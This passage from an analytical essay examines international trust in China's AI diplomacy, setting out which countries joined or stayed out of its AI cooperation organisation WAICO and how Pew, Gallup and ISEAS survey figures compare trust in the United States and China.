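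WAICO members mostly say they joined to get help. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining showed its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry didn't mention whether China keeps its promises, and it didn't need to, because Ethiopia gives up very little by joining and can accept Chinese training and American software at the same time.

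Several members are keeping ties with both China and the West. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. They would have less reason to stay in both groups if they had decided that China, and not the West, was the dependable partner.

Some of the absences from the WAICO agreement are more informative. Although BRICS has brought China together with other large emerging economies for years, only seven of its 11 members had signed the agreement by the end of July. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not.

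Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* notes India's absence from the body. India fought a deadly border clash with China in 2020 and hosted its own global AI summit in February 2026, so it had a reason to distrust China and a forum of its own to promote. Saudi Arabia instead joined the Western-led partnership, according to Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future*. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are also building huge data centres with American chips, which Washington could cut off. Their absence may therefore reflect their need for Nvidia's chips more than their opinion of Xi.

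In Southeast Asia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand weren't among the first 37 signatories. Singapore ranks third in the index of AI capacity, just behind China, and has less need of training. The Philippines has had a maritime dispute with China for years. Thailand's absence is the most surprising, because its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, attended the opening in Shanghai and praised China's work on AI governance, according to China Today.

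Buying Chinese AI may be a better sign of trust than joining a Chinese organisation. Graylin reports that foreign demand now drives growth at China's AI laboratories, because few Chinese customers pay for text models. But open models reduce how much trust a buyer needs. A hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing bans exports the next day. It needs to trust China only to provide updates and not to have hidden anything harmful in the model. If China did restrict its best models, foreign customers would have to rent access from Chinese companies, and their willingness to do so would be much stronger evidence of trust.

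### What people say in surveys

Opinion surveys cover countries whether or not they joined anything, and they allow a comparison with the United States. Three organisations have asked useful questions:

- The Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January 8 and April 26, 2025, and also surveyed Americans that spring.
- Gallup interviews roughly 1,000 adults in most of the world's countries every year, and asks whether they approve of the job performance of the leadership of China, the United States and other powers.
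- ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research body in Singapore, surveyed 2,023 people in Southeast Asia in January and February 2025. They were officials, researchers, journalists, businesspeople and activists, so the results show what well-informed people think and not what the public thinks.

| What the survey asked | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the country's leadership (Gallup, median of over 130 countries, 2025) | 31% | 36% |
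| Have a favourable view of the country (Pew, median of 10 high-income countries, 2025) | 35% | 32% |
| Have confidence in its leader to do the right thing in world affairs (Pew, same 10 countries) | 24% | 22% |
| Are confident it will do the right thing for peace, security, prosperity and governance (ISEAS, 2025) | 47% | 37% |
| Trust it to regulate AI effectively (Pew, median of 25 countries, 2025) | 37% | 27% |

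China leads the United States only on Gallup's question, and that lead is recent. Between 2024 and 2025, approval of American leadership fell from 39% to 31%, while approval of China's rose from 32% to 36%. Pew found a similar change in its ten rich countries, where favourable views of the United States fell from 51% to 35% in a year and favourable views of China rose from 23% to 32%. In both surveys, about two-thirds of the change in the gap came from the fall in America's ratings and the rest from the rise in China's.

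Something similar happened in Trump's first term. Gallup's approval rating for American leadership fell from 48% in 2016 to 30% in 2017, while China's stayed at 31%. China led only because the American rating had fallen, and by 2023, under Biden, the United States was ahead again by 41% to 30%. China's own rating did rise in 2025, so some people probably do think better of it now, but a good part of its lead could disappear under the next American president.

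Responses to Pew's question about leaders don't suggest that Xi's long tenure made foreigners trust him. When Pew asked, he had been in power for more than 12 years and had made the same promises of stability throughout. Yet he did no better than Trump in the ten rich countries, where Trump was unusually unpopular at the time. These countries are mostly American allies, and people in poorer countries tend to see China more favourably, so the result doesn't represent world opinion.

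In Pew's survey of 25 countries, people trusted China less than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The EU was far ahead of both, at 53%. The interviews began in the last days of Biden's presidency and continued for three months after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, yet the United States still finished ten points ahead of China. Only four of the 25 countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) later signed the first WAICO agreement. A survey of all the WAICO members would surely find more trust in China.

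The ISEAS survey shows that governments don't need to trust China to join its organisation. ISEAS asked respondents whether their region should choose China or the United States if it had to align with one of them. More than 70% of the Indonesians chose China, and more than 70% of the Vietnamese chose the United States. Both countries had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026. Across the region, 50.5% had chosen China in 2024, and 52.3% chose the United States in 2025. The interviews finished before Trump's worldwide tariffs that April, so the American lead may not have lasted.

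Among those who distrusted China in the ISEAS survey, the most common reason was fear that it could use its economic and military power against their own country. Respondents could have this fear even if they considered China consistent. A Filipino official, for example, might distrust China because they are quite certain that it will keep pressing its claims in the South China Sea for the next 20 years.

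None of the questions in the table was about whether China keeps its agreements. Someone could expect China to regulate AI strictly at home and still doubt that it would keep its promises to other countries. All the questions except Gallup's were also asked more than a year before China founded WAICO. The answers are good evidence that China hasn't yet won a general reputation for dependability, but they reveal little about whether it deserves one.

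### Convenient timing and steady aims

China's defenders can reasonably reply to the charge of opportunism that a government may choose a convenient moment to pursue something it has wanted for years. A charity that has campaigned for a new clinic for a decade would naturally launch its biggest appeal in the week the old clinic closes, and that timing wouldn't mean it had only just started to care about health.

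The record from 2023 and 2024 supports this reply. China published its Initiative, signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN while Washington was fully engaged in AI diplomacy, so its interest can't have started as a response to the later American retreat.

But the reply works only if we can identify China's steady aim. If China mainly wants developing countries to share in AI, a partner in Zambia can expect the help to continue. If it mainly wants more influence over the rules, it could pursue that aim just as steadily while offering help only when useful. China chose to build its own organisation in Shanghai when it could have offered the same help through the UN. That choice fits the second aim better, though it doesn't rule out the first.

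China's two aims, helping developing countries and gaining influence, could lead to different choices if the United States reversed its position. A president who took office in 2029 might, for example, offer several billion dollars for the UN's AI fund, on condition that China match the money and let the UN decide how to spend it. If China cared most about developing countries, it would have good reason to accept, and could fold WAICO's training into the larger programme. It would probably praise the UN but keep its money with WAICO in Shanghai if influence mattered more.
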